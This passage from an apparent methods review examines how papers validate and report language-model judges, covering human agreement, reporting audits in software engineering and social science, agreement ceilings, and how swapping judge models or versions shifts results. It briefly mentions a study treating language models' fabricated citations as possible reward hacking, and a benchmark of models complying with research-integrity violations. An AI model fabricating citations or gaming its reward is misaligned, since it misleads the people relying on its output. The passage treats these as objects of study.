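The judge agreed exactly with the author's labels on 66.7% to 98.1% of responses, depending on the type of label. Always giving the most common label would have produced about the same agreement for most label types. On task success, for example, the author labelled 36 of the 54 responses full successes, so always answering "full success" would have been right 66.7% of the time. On safety risk, the judge did worse than always giving the most common label, and it gave the correct label to none of the responses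 that the author considered risky.

Reynolds repeated the test with three judge models and two levels of information. No combination identified more than two of the 11 partial successes. The combination with the highest overall agreement achieved it partly by never labelling anything a partial success, so higher agreement did not mean that the judge was better at recognising these rare cases.

The test used only 18 items, with provisional labels from one person. Three responses to the same item are also not independent. After accounting for this, Reynolds could not distinguish the judge's chance-corrected agreement from that of a constant answer for four of the six label types. The test therefore does not show that safety judges are generally poor.

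*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a judge to help decide whether citations written by language models were real. Its system reached 96% accuracy on an early test set, but 88% of the citations in that set were real. Labeling every citation real would have made only four more errors, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.125). The set contained six fabricated citations, too few to show whether the system could detect them.

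In a later check, the system caught 78% of 73 citations that the author had labelled as fabricated (95% interval: 67% to 86%). This figure is much more useful than the 96% because it measures the judge's intended task. However, all the labels still came from the author, and the paper acknowledges the lack of independent annotators.

Authors also have to decide which output of the judge to validate. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses judges that make several decisions before producing a final label, and it validates the final labels because errors can accumulate. If a label depends on three decisions that are each right 95% of the time, all three will be right only about 86% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

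The six raters in that check were the first author, three volunteers and two language models (Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol). The paper reports the judge's agreement with the four people, with the two models and with all six raters together. Only the agreement with the four people counts as human validation.

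## Software engineering and social science papers

The audits described so far cover research about language models, so the gaps they found could be specific to that field. Audits from 2026 examine how software engineering and social science papers report their use of these models. The software engineering audit tallies how papers describe their prompts, regardless of what the model was used for. The social science audit looks at models that label data, a task much closer to judging.

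### Prompts in software engineering papers

Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, started with 2,090 papers published since 2022 at the field's three leading conferences, ICSE, FSE and ASE. They dropped papers shorter than seven pages and papers without any of their keywords, such as "LLM", "GPT" or "prompt", which left 684. They then used three language models to screen the full texts for original studies that used a generative model to automate a software task, and kept every paper that at least one of the three classified as relevant. In a test against the team's own screening of ICSE papers, this rule kept 98% of the relevant papers, but about a third of the papers it kept were irrelevant. The full screening left 332 papers, and the team cut these to 286 after reading them.

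Six researchers answered 11 questions about the papers. They first held two trial rounds, in which they read some of the same papers, to agree on what the questions meant. In the main round, only one researcher read each paper, apart from a small spot check, and the team does not report how often two readers agreed.

Of the papers, 92.3% named their model, but only 16.4% gave the exact version. A paper had to give a snapshot or date, such as "0125" or "2024-05-13", to meet this definition, and "gpt-3.5" did not count. None of the audits of language research applied this definition to all its papers.

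The rule also excluded names with a parameter count, such as "llama3 70b", which 39.2% of the papers gave. Such names often identify a downloadable model, so the share of papers whose model cannot be identified is lower than 84%. It is probably still high, because four of the five most used models came from OpenAI.

Authors reported settings far more often than model versions. About 70% of the papers gave at least one setting, most often the temperature. The temperature is usually in the same few lines of code as the model identifier, so many of these authors could have reported both.

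#### What reviewers say they want

Korn and colleagues also emailed 612 people who had served between 2022 and 2024 on the three conferences' programme committees, which review submissions. Of the 105 who responded, 92 answered every closed question, and the team excluded three of those for lack of relevant experience. The remaining 89 rated each detail as essential, desirable, exceptional or not recommended.

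The team classed seven details as essential, based on the ratings. The table shows how many papers reported each one in full:

| Detail | Papers that report it (%) | Reviewers who call it essential (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 16.4 | 82.0 |
| Prompting as a threat to validity | 21.7 | 60.7 |
| Description of the prompt and its structure | 66.1 | 87.6 |
| Exact prompt, word for word | 57.7 | 68.5 |
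| Name of the model | 92.3 | 97.8 |
| Reasons for the design of the prompt | 51.4 | 55.1 |
| Prompting techniques used | 62.2 | 61.8 |

The version has by far the largest gap, at 66 percentage points. The next largest, 39 points, is for discussing whether a different prompt could have changed the results. The paper's abstract also lists prompt justification among the main mismatches, but that gap is under four points. It is small because reviewers are about as divided on the matter as authors are, not because the practice is good, since almost half the papers gave no full justification.

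Korn and colleagues suggest page limits as one reason for the omissions. That is plausible for prompts, which can run to a page or more, but less so for release dates, which take ten characters. Korn and colleagues also suggest that researchers may not know that providers update models without changing their names, or may consider the differences between versions negligible.

The reviewers' answers are harder to reconcile with the hundreds of papers these conferences accepted without the version. If three reviewers each have an 82% chance of considering it essential, the chance that none of them does is under 1%. Reviewers may have become stricter since they read those papers, or they may call a detail essential and still not reject a paper that lacks it. Also, only 15% of those invited completed the survey, and they may care more about reporting than those who didn't.

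The team's guideline adds four less important items to the seven above. Reporting improved slightly over the years, but the median paper never met more than six of the 11.

#### Other evidence from the same conferences

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) examined 72 security-related papers from 2023 and 2024. They came from the same three conferences, a fourth software engineering conference and four security conferences. Two researchers read each paper and looked for nine common mistakes in research with language models. More than 20% of the papers left it unclear which model they had used. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the mistakes that the researchers found, which fits the low figure for threats to validity. The two audits probably share some papers, so they are not fully independent.

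Even authors who share their materials often leave something out. Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, tried to repeat 18 studies from ICSE and ASE 2024. Thirteen were too incomplete to run. Of the other five, they partly reproduced two and fully reproduced none.

#### How close this comes to judging

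The models in the audit by Korn and colleagues mostly wrote, tested or repaired code. Baltes and colleagues classify such models as tools for software engineers, separate from judges. Researchers can often check such a tool by running its code, so human validation matters less, and the audit did not count it.

Some of the 286 papers may have used a judge as well, but probably not many. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, found 42 software engineering papers that used judges, 27 of them to assess generated code. Twenty-six of the 42 date from 2025, whereas many papers in the prompt audit were probably written by mid-2024. The 42 papers would be a natural sample for an audit of judges in this field. However, He and colleagues checked whether the papers' methods were clear enough to replicate, so the sample may leave out papers with poor reporting.

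The prompt audit found that 57.7% of papers gave complete prompts and another 11.9% gave the exact wording for only some of their prompts or models. This second group would include a paper that printed the prompt for its code generator but omitted the one for its judge. The audit does not show how many papers did this.

The figures for versions and prompts can reasonably be compared with those for language models in general. The 16.4% for versions is lower than the 29% for early ChatGPT papers, but that review also accepted the dates of the experiments in place of a version, so software engineers seem about as vague about versions as language researchers. Their 57.7% for exact prompts is well below the 91% in the early ChatGPT papers and close to the 49.1% that Ko and colleagues found in medical journals, where the auditors also looked for the exact prompt.

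### Labelling in social science papers

In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched eight leading journals for papers that prompted a language model to measure a social concept, such as sentiment or political ideology. Of 2,143 papers published between 2022 and September 2025, 246 contained a keyword and 27 met the criteria. Those papers contain 50 measurement tasks, with up to ten in a single paper.

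The researchers kept every qualifying paper, so the counts for these journals have no sampling error. Of the 27 papers, 20 came from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and *Nature Human Behaviour*, and the other seven came from three political science journals. None came from the three sociology journals.

In 47 of the 50 tasks the model labelled or coded data, and in the other three it simulated survey participants. The audit generally excluded papers that evaluate language models themselves, so it contains few judges in the narrow sense. But labelling works in much the same way as judging, so the checklist by Doğruöz and colleagues has the same questions for authors who use a model as an "evaluator" and those who use it as an "annotator", including which of the two roles the model had.

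Unlike a judge, a model that labels tweets written by people can't favour its own output. But its errors lead to false claims about people rather than about a model.

#### How the papers validated their labels

Desai and colleagues distinguish six kinds of evidence that a measurement is valid:

- **Convergent:** the labels match another measure of the same concept, such as human labels.
- **Face:** the labels look plausible on a quick inspection.
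- **Hypothesis:** the labels behave as theory predicts. For example, sentiment scores from a person's writing should predict later symptoms of depression.
- **Predictive:** the labels correlate with outside quantities that should be related to them.
- **Discriminant:** the labels do not measure something else. One team searched a model's training data for its validation datasets, in case the model had memorised the answers.
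- **Content:** the labels cover every part of the concept.

Most papers relied on the first kind, and hypothesis validity came a distant second. Of the 42 tasks with any validation, 28 had only one kind of evidence. The main counts are:

| Validation reported | Papers | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with another measure of the same concept | 22 | 39 |
| – with human labels or survey answers | 16 | 30 |
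| – with another computational method | 12 | 16 |
| None | 6 | 8 |

(A figure in the paper gives 38 tasks in the first row instead of 39.) Some tasks used both comparisons, and the totals suggest that about nine tasks were compared only with the output of another program, which is weak evidence if nobody has checked that program. Eight tasks used an off-the-shelf tool such as LIWC, which counts words from fixed lists, and in six of them the authors did not test whether the tool worked on their data.

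Authors reported some form of validation for 84% of the tasks, but compared the model with human coders for only 60%. Even among the papers that made this comparison, five did not report how well their human coders agreed, and some checked only a tiny part of the data, in one case 50 of 68,000 posts.

Counting by paper can also hide gaps in validation. Sultan and colleagues (2024) used a model to label headlines for four concepts and validated only the one most central to their question. Desai and colleagues infer that some authors skip validation because a label seems less important rather than because they lack a method. Authors who use a judge to score several qualities could easily make the same choice.

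#### Comparison with text-generation papers

Counted by paper, 16 of the 27 (59%) compared the model with human data, against the 37.4% that Yang and colleagues found among text-generation papers with a judge. This is the fairest comparison between the fields, because both figures concern models making judgments that people could also make. But the social science audit was more lenient, because it counted comparisons with human data that others had already published, which the text-generation audit would often have missed, and it did not require authors to report a figure for agreement.

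The social science figure also includes seven papers designed to evaluate how well models perform such tasks, which account for 21 of the 50 tasks. Like the multilingual papers on evaluation methods, such studies usually need human labels. If all 21 tasks included a comparison with people, only nine of the other 29 (31%) did. That is the lowest possible figure, but it suggests that researchers who simply use a model to label data may not validate it much more often than those who use a judge. Human validation is also missing from some work outside language research.

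In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers that test models on social science labelling or give advice about it. Of the 85 that recommended using models, 48 (56.5%) disregarded validation. Since 77 of the 93 had tested models on real datasets, many of the 48 probably compared labels themselves without telling readers to do the same. The 56.5% therefore better describes published advice than the share of researchers who skip validation.

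#### What the papers disclosed

All but one of the 27 papers named the model, and 22 (81%) gave the prompt. Desai and colleagues did not count how many gave the exact model version, but they note that authors often wrote only a product name such as "ChatGPT". Eleven papers (41%) reported the temperature or a similar setting.

The rate of prompt disclosure in the social science papers is higher than the 57.7% in software engineering, perhaps because a labelling prompt is often a single question. The social science audit also included appendices, where authors have more room, which supports the idea that page limits keep some prompts out of conference papers. The audit covered only 27 papers, though, so the rate could easily be quite different in other journals. There is also no figure for how consistently the auditors coded the papers. Two people each coded a separate half, and the lead coder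 then reviewed the other's work.

In 29 of the 50 tasks, the published prompt gave the concept as a single word or short phrase, such as "offensive", without defining it. Only four tasks used a definition that specified what to include and exclude. Halterman and Keith found in 2025 that a longer definition can make a model less accurate. Desai and colleagues therefore ask authors to define the concept in the paper and check the labels against that definition, whether or not the prompt includes it.

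They also checked for two details that the audits of language research mostly ignored. Only four papers explained how they turned the model's reply into a number or category, and ten explained what they did when the model gave no usable answer. One team discarded posts that triggered a content filter, and another repeated the question until the model returned a number.

These choices matter just as much for a judge. Suppose a judge scores 200 chatbot replies for safety but refuses to assess 20 of them because they describe violence. If 15 of those 20 are unsafe, along with 15 of the other 180, the true rate of unsafe replies is 15%. A paper that drops the refusals would report 8.3%, and a reader could not detect the error even if the paper gave the judge's version and full prompt.

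## How papers report the human labels used to check judges

A judge's reported agreement with human raters depends on the raters as well as the judge. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, a 2026 study of AI search tools, the same three judges agreed with one annotator on 80–90% of claims and with another on 90–95%. The annotators labelled different claims, which may explain some of the gap. But one judge, GPT-5.2, also flagged 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the overstatement criterion more strictly.

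The number of raters also affects measured agreement. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images that a judge had also scored. The judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person, but 0.73 with their majority label. The likely reason, which *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) gives for a similar result, is that combining several people's ratings smooths out individual noise. A reader who sees only the 0.73 could easily think this judge is better than one with a kappa of 0.58 against a single rater.

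Readers also need the raters' instructions, to check that they match the judge's prompt. They need to know how much the raters agreed, which indicates how hard the task is for people.

Two audits from 2026 counted how often papers give these details. Both cover human annotation or evaluation in general, and neither gives separate rates for the labels used to check judges.

### Human annotation in 1,603 papers

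*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) counts annotation tasks instead of papers, because one paper may use experts for one task and crowdworkers for another. The researchers searched titles and abstracts from the main ACL conferences and one journal for 34 terms such as "human evaluation" and "annotator". This gave them 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025.

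Their taxonomy has 26 categories in seven groups: general task description, agreement, workload, recruitment and qualifications, pay, demographics, and quality control. Twelve researchers first applied it by hand to a gold set of 41 papers with 72 tasks. At least two people coded each paper, and they settled disagreements by discussion or with a third coder. The language model Gemini-3.1-Pro then coded the large sample.

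The model's Krippendorff's alpha against the gold set was 0.606, compared with 0.585 between the human coders. This doesn't show that the model codes papers better than people do, because the 0.606 compares its answers with labels the team had already discussed and corrected, while the 0.585 compares individual coders' answers before any discussion. Against those individual answers, the model's alpha was 0.602, but its raw agreement was 74.8%, below the 79.2% between people. The model was roughly as consistent as a human coder, at least on these papers. The gold set leaves out papers whose tasks were hard to count, so the model may have done worse on the full sample.

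Papers most often reported how raters were recruited (90.4% of tasks), the raters' expertise (86.5%) and the number of items (86.0%). The expertise figure is misleading because it includes 1,061 tasks that the model classified as needing no special knowledge. If those tasks are not counted as reporting expertise, the figure falls to 47% of all tasks, based on the paper's counts.

Training was the detail reported least often among those the team highlights, at 18.7%, followed by language proficiency (24.0%) and guidelines complete enough to repeat the task (34.1%). Most details became more common over time:

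| Detail reported | 2018–2021 (% of tasks) | 2022–2025 (% of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the raters | 86.9 | 91.7 |
| Total number of raters | 49.5 | 68.4 |
| Number of raters per item | 68.9 | 63.2 |
| Guidelines | 20.1 | 39.8 |
| Training | 12.9 | 21.0 |
| Language proficiency | 17.6 | 26.2 |
| Measure of agreement between raters | 34.5 | 42.0 |
| Method of resolving disagreements | 22.6 | 24.4 |

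Over the whole period, about 40% of tasks had a measure of agreement. Excluding the 303 tasks in which people wrote text, where agreement does not apply, raises this to 45%. (One row of the paper's own table puts the reporting of agreement values above 99%, which cannot be right if most tasks have no measure at all.)

The team also calculated the share of applicable details reported for each task. This share rose steadily until 2021 and more slowly after 2022, when the ACL conferences introduced a checklist that covers annotation. The team therefore detected no large immediate effect from the checklist. It may have formalised habits that were already spreading, and a small effect would be hard to detect with only four years on either side.

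People who check a judge usually do so by rating model outputs. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers reported recruitment, pay, training and quality control less often for this kind of work than for building datasets, and that the gap persisted throughout the period they studied. One reason may be that a dataset is the main product of its paper, while a human evaluation often takes up a single paragraph near the end.

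The rates are probably somewhat too high for judge checks, because a paper that mentions a 50-item check only in its appendix would not match the search terms. The team compared its sample with a random one and found differences in both directions, but that comparison also covered all kinds of annotation, not only judge checks.

### Human evaluation of longer texts

In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) focused on people who evaluate generated text. They started with 9,172 papers from five ACL conferences between 2023 and 2025. They then used keywords and a majority vote of three language models to select 1,891 that seemed to have human raters evaluate longer texts, such as summaries and dialogue.

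Five people then read a sample of 356 papers from 2024 and 2025 and confirmed that 284 met the criteria. They checked each paper for 20 details and gave credit for any information at all, however incomplete. These rates matter most to a reader who wants to assess a judge:

| Detail reported | Papers (%) |
|---|---|
| Number of items rated | 85 |
| Number of raters | 77 |
| Any information on the raters' background | 71 |
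| Guidelines for the raters | 52 |
| Agreement between the raters | 46 |
| Method of resolving disagreements | 31 |
| Steps to ensure the quality of the ratings | 22 |
| Number of items used to calculate agreement | 17 |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10 |

The median paper reported seven of the 20 details, although Mei and colleagues expected 15 or 16 to apply to most studies. Papers that gave the numbers typically had three raters and 170 items. No paper used a power analysis, which calculates how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

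Mei and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini code the larger set of papers, but its accuracy on a validation sample varied widely. It was right about guidelines only 50% of the time, no better than chance for a yes-or-no question. The researchers therefore reported its results only for questions with an accuracy above 75%. The hand-coded rates are better evidence, though they also have some error. On a test set of five papers, the three contributing coders matched the lead authors' answers to yes-or-no questions 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

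About half of the 284 papers also used a judge. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among papers that used human ratings to check the judge. This is the closest either audit comes to a finding about such checks, but it is weak because they give no separate percentages and coded only the first human evaluation in each paper. If a paper had people compare two systems and later check the judge, the audit covered only the comparison.

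Still, the 46% allows a rough estimate for papers that use a judge. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues found that 37.4% of text-generation papers with a judge compared it with people. If 46% of those also reported agreement between the raters, only about one in six papers with a judge would report both the comparison and the agreement. The true share may be higher, because authors who check their judge are probably more careful than average.

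### A judge at 85% and two raters at 80%

Suppose a paper reports that its judge agreed with a human rater on 85 of 100 answers, each marked acceptable or unacceptable. Unless the paper also reports how often two people agree on these answers, the reader can't tell whether 85% is good. If a second person would have agreed with the rater on 98 answers, the judge is a poor substitute for a person, and the authors should improve its prompt or choose another model. If a second person would have agreed on only 80, that would suggest the question is ambiguous and the authors should first clarify their definition of "acceptable".

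Now suppose the paper reports the second figure, and it is 80%. Then the judge matched the first rater, Ana, at least as well as the second rater, Ben, did. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the judge is more accurate than people. With only 100 answers, the five-point gap could easily be chance.

The two figures also leave open where the judge went wrong. Ana and Ben agreed on 80 answers and disagreed on 20, and the judge's 15 disagreements with Ana could fall in either group. The extreme cases are:

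| | All 15 where Ana and Ben disagreed | All 15 where Ana and Ben agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with Ana | 85 | 85 |
| Judge agrees with Ben | 95 | 65 |
| Judge contradicts both | 0 | 15 |

In the first case, the judge never contradicts a verdict that both people share, while in the second it contradicts almost a fifth of those verdicts. The paper could show how often this happened by also reporting the judge's agreement with Ben. If that were also 85%, the judge would have contradicted both raters on exactly five answers.

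Some papers report enough to compare the judge's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labelled 90 model responses for rule violations, with two people per response. The judge agreed with the raters 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (88.9%).

Agreement between the human labelers can also be low. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) used a judge to decide whether a model had given in to a user's pressure, and reports a kappa of about 0.40 between two people and 0.41 to 0.47 between people and the judge. The paper attributes most of the error to ambiguous cases rather than a systematic failure of the judge. That may be right, but the comparison used only 30 items, and similar kappas do not show that the judge disagreed with people on the same items where people disagreed with each other.

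### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Researchers often treat agreement between people as the upper limit on a machine's score. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed that it approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. On this view, a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time has exceeded the limit if people agree with each other 80% of the time.

But agreement between two people understates the real limit, because both of them make mistakes. If two raters are each right with probability $p$, make their errors independently and choose between two labels, they agree with probability

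$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Suppose two human raters choose between two labels and are equally accurate, and that the raters and the judge make errors independently. If the raters agree on 80% of items, each is right about 89% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with either rater on 89% of items, so the ceiling on a judge's agreement with one rater is 89% rather than 80%. A judge that agrees with one rater 85% of the time would be right on about 95% of items, more often than either rater.

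The assumption of independent errors is strong. If Ana wrote the judge's prompt, or both she and the judge prefer long answers, they will make some of the same mistakes, and their agreement will overstate the judge's accuracy. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) treats any result above its estimated ceiling as a warning that the ceiling is too low, that test labels have leaked to the model, or that the result and the ceiling come from different procedures. It does not allow the conclusion that the model is superhuman.

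The ceiling also depends on what the judge is compared with. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used 80 people's ratings of second-language speech. Pairs of raters correlated at only 0.39 on average, but an individual rater correlated at about 0.6 with the average of all 80. That average had so little noise that a perfect scorer could have reached a correlation of 0.99 with it. A model that reached 0.6 would have matched a typical rater but still been far below that limit.

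#### Items on which people agree

A judge can also match the human average and still make clear mistakes. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, tested this on MNLI, a dataset in which five people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Overall, the judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, agreed with the majority label at an alpha of 0.72, slightly above the 0.70 among the people. But on the 58% of items where all five people agreed, it gave a different label 11% of the time. On SNLI, a similar dataset, it differed from the unanimous label 20% of the time.

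A judge's errors are harder to see on items where people disagree. If two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, even a random answer will match one of them, so a dataset full of such items makes any judge look about as good as a person. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how much the human labelers agreed.

Their comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge, since people agree perfectly on the unanimous items by definition. A sixth person would probably have contradicted some of those labels too. The 11% and 20% are still informative because they cover the cases where a judge's verdict is hardest to defend as a matter of opinion.

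### Are judges held to a higher standard than people?

Defenders of judges could object that these demands are one-sided. For years, researchers accepted human evaluations without asking who the raters were or whether they agreed, and more than half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read still give no agreement figure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of language-model judges, concedes that researchers do not agree on how to collect human judgments, and that annotators often understand the criteria differently from the researchers who wrote them. On this view, it is unreasonable to reject a judge for disagreeing with labels that may be poor.

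The objection is right that human labels can be unreliable. If a paper reports 75% agreement between a judge and one unnamed rater, the rater may well be at fault for the disagreements. Papers should therefore report more about their raters, because without those details readers can't tell whether the rater or the judge is to blame. Poor human labels can also make a bad judge look acceptable, as the contested items in MNLI did.

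Model judges need some scrutiny that human raters do not. Elangovan and colleagues point out that human errors tend to be random, whereas a model's errors are more systematic. If three raters each have their own quirks, averaging their scores partly cancels these out. A single model judge that favours confident answers will favour them in every verdict, so averaging 5,000 verdicts does not remove the bias.

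Adding more judges may not solve this. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges agreed with one another far more than the human annotators did when scoring legal reasoning, but the judges' scores shared a pattern that the annotators' scores did not. Reporting only the judges' agreement would have made them look more trustworthy than the annotators.

A fairer test is whether a judge does as well as another person would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the judge agrees with the rest about as well as that person did. The method requires the same people to label every item, which is often impractical.

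Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their test repeatedly draws at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and recalculates the agreement. The judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than a set margin, 10% by default. About 100 items are often enough. The researchers advise against using the test if chance-corrected agreement between the people is below 0.2, because there is then too little agreement for the judge to preserve.

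They ran it with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), and in 95 (47%) when each used the best of five prompting methods. The second figure may be too high, since trying five methods gives a judge more chances to pass. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one dataset is weak evidence that it would pass on another.

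Many judges fail the test even though it does not require perfection. It also requires several human labels per item, which is more than some papers collect. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, suggests a cheaper approach for authors who cannot justify fully replacing human raters with a judge. The judge scores every item, people rate a subsample, and the analysis combines the two. The subsample includes more of the kinds of items on which the judge predicts human ratings poorly. Because the human ratings then contribute directly to the result, it is even more important to report the raters' instructions and agreement than when the ratings are only used to check the judge.

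## Whether the missing details change results

Auditors count how often papers omit the judge's version, prompts and human checks because these details could affect a paper's conclusions. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether they do, most by changing something about the judge, keeping the judged items the same and comparing the verdicts.

### A different judge model

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether the result of comparing two systems depends on which company's model is the judge. They used 4,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. The votes covered nine systems in 33 pairings. Five judges from three companies compared the same answers with the same prompt, once in each order. If a judge's choice changed with the order, Han and Kim recorded a tie. They had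 registered their hypotheses and analysis beforehand.

Individual verdicts matched the votes poorly, with a median kappa of 0.22. This is less of a concern because each vote came from one person, and errors on single items can cancel out over a hundred comparisons. Han and Kim therefore also ranked the nine systems by each judge's verdicts and compared the result with the voters' ranking. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. They had predicted a median tau above 0.8, but it was 0.67.

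| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with voters' ranking | Clear conclusions (of 23) | Conclusions matching the voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |

The last two columns cover the 23 pairings in which the voters had a statistically significant preference. A paper that used Haiku or Flash-Lite as its judge would have reached the voters' conclusion in 22 of them, and the choice between the two would have made no difference. A paper that used Luna would have reached a clear conclusion in 14, and 7 of those would have disagreed with the voters.

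Collecting more verdicts would not have resolved the judges' disagreement with voters. In samples of up to 100 verdicts per pairing, Luna's verdicts did not settle on the voters' preference in 16 of the 23 pairings, Opus's in eight and Sonnet's in six. Some of the disagreement was systematic. For example, voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus and Sonnet judges both ranked it fourth.

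Authors without human labels often repeat a comparison with a second judge. In this experiment, conclusions that two judges shared were right more often than a single judge's (90% versus 80%), but all of the gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Luna reached the same conclusion in only eight of the 23 pairings. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23, including the one that both got wrong.

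Luna's result may not be typical of the model. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet used a little reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether the model or the setting caused the result. Without Luna, the median tau rises to 0.78, just below the predicted level. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge, for logistical reasons, after seeing some of the results. The votes record which answer people preferred, which isn't always the more correct one.

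The choice of judge can matter very little when the task is more clear-cut. *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models go along with requests that violate research integrity. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged the same responses and agreed on 96.3% of the 20,548 for which both gave a valid verdict, with a kappa of 0.94. Agreement was lowest, at 92.4%, for requests that disguised their purpose. The two experiments probably differ mostly because it is easier to define whether a response complies with a forbidden request than which of two answers is better.

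### A different version of the same model

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. The models rated each paper from 1 to 4 on the conference's own form, and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept. Claude Opus 4.6 voted to accept 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers, and Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, 10%. Between the two versions, 95 papers went from accept to reject and none went the other way. The drop from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Hydrogen was about as large, from 68% to 15% of 60 papers.

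Random variation cannot explain changes of this size. When Guo ran these four models a second time on a smaller set of 22 to 24 papers, between one and five papers switched from one category to the other.

Other updates had little effect on the share of papers accepted. In five of the eleven pairs of consecutive versions that Guo compared, the share changed by no more than 12 percentage points. In the other six, it fell by 25 to 71 points. Even when the share barely changed, some versions ranked the papers very differently. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna both accepted none of the papers, so the share could not fall, but their estimates of where each paper ranked among all submissions correlated at only 0.10.

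The two Opus versions agreed much better on the order of the papers than on how many to accept. On 57 papers, their rankings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for two runs of the same version. If each version had picked its own top 30%, about 12 of the 17 papers would have been the same. Omitting the version therefore matters most when a paper reports an absolute figure, such as the share of responses that are safe. If a paper judges all its systems with one version, a general change in strictness affects them all and may not change their order.

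Leaving out the judge's version can mislead readers when authors copy a competitor's score from an earlier paper. Suppose they score their own system with a strict new version of the judge, but the earlier paper used a lenient older one. The competitor could score higher even if its answers are worse, and readers could not detect the problem unless both papers named the version they used.

#### How far the peer-review result applies elsewhere

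Peer review exaggerates the effect of a change in strictness. The models almost never used the ends of the scale, giving a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so a slightly harsher judge can change many papers' scores from one to the other. On the 24 papers that all the models reviewed, the median paper's estimated position fell from the 55th percentile with Opus 4.6 to the 45th with Opus 5.5, but the share of papers accepted fell from 82% to 12%. A judge that scores answers out of 100 would probably show a much smaller change.

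The experiment also doesn't show which version is the better judge. Guo registered tests against the conference's decisions, due on 16 December 2026.

The effect is similar but milder in essay scoring. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. All five version changes altered how severely the judge marked, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The most lenient and most severe of the 12 judges differed by 219 points on the Portuguese essays, although all 12 had correlations with human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. Reporting only the correlation can therefore conceal that a judge marks very harshly.

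Two of Sunkavalli's registered predictions failed. The first was that correcting for judges' severity would change which ones agreed best with people, but the largest reversal was well within what chance could produce. The second was that a new version of a judge would become harsher or milder while its agreement with people stayed the same. Agreement also changed in four of the five cases, so comparing the new version with human scores would usually have given some warning.

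The direction in which a new model version will shift scores is hard to predict. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three downloadable models as judges of research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the evidence for Gemma was too weak to show a direction. The new Mistral model gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, though it wrote a different, specific justification for each. The same Mistral model easily distinguished good computer code from bad. Zhang and Yang also describe an earlier audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which found no robust gain in accuracy between neighbouring releases of MiniMax's models.

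### A different prompt, scale or setting

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) report the most reassuring results in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*. They created 120 judges by combining ten models, three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales. The judges rated about 500 sentences for how positive or how toxic they were. Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted all ratings to a scale from 1 to 7 and compared them with the average rating that 10 to 15 people gave each sentence.

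Judges' average ratings differed from people's by only 0.11 points, and by more than 0.3 points in 7% of cases. Prompt detail made little difference for positive or negative sentiment. For toxicity, a long prompt with examples reduced the average deviation from 0.21 to 0.12 points. Errors on single sentences were larger than these averages suggest, because ratings that are too high and too low cancel out. Most toxicity judges were off by more than half a point on a typical sentence.

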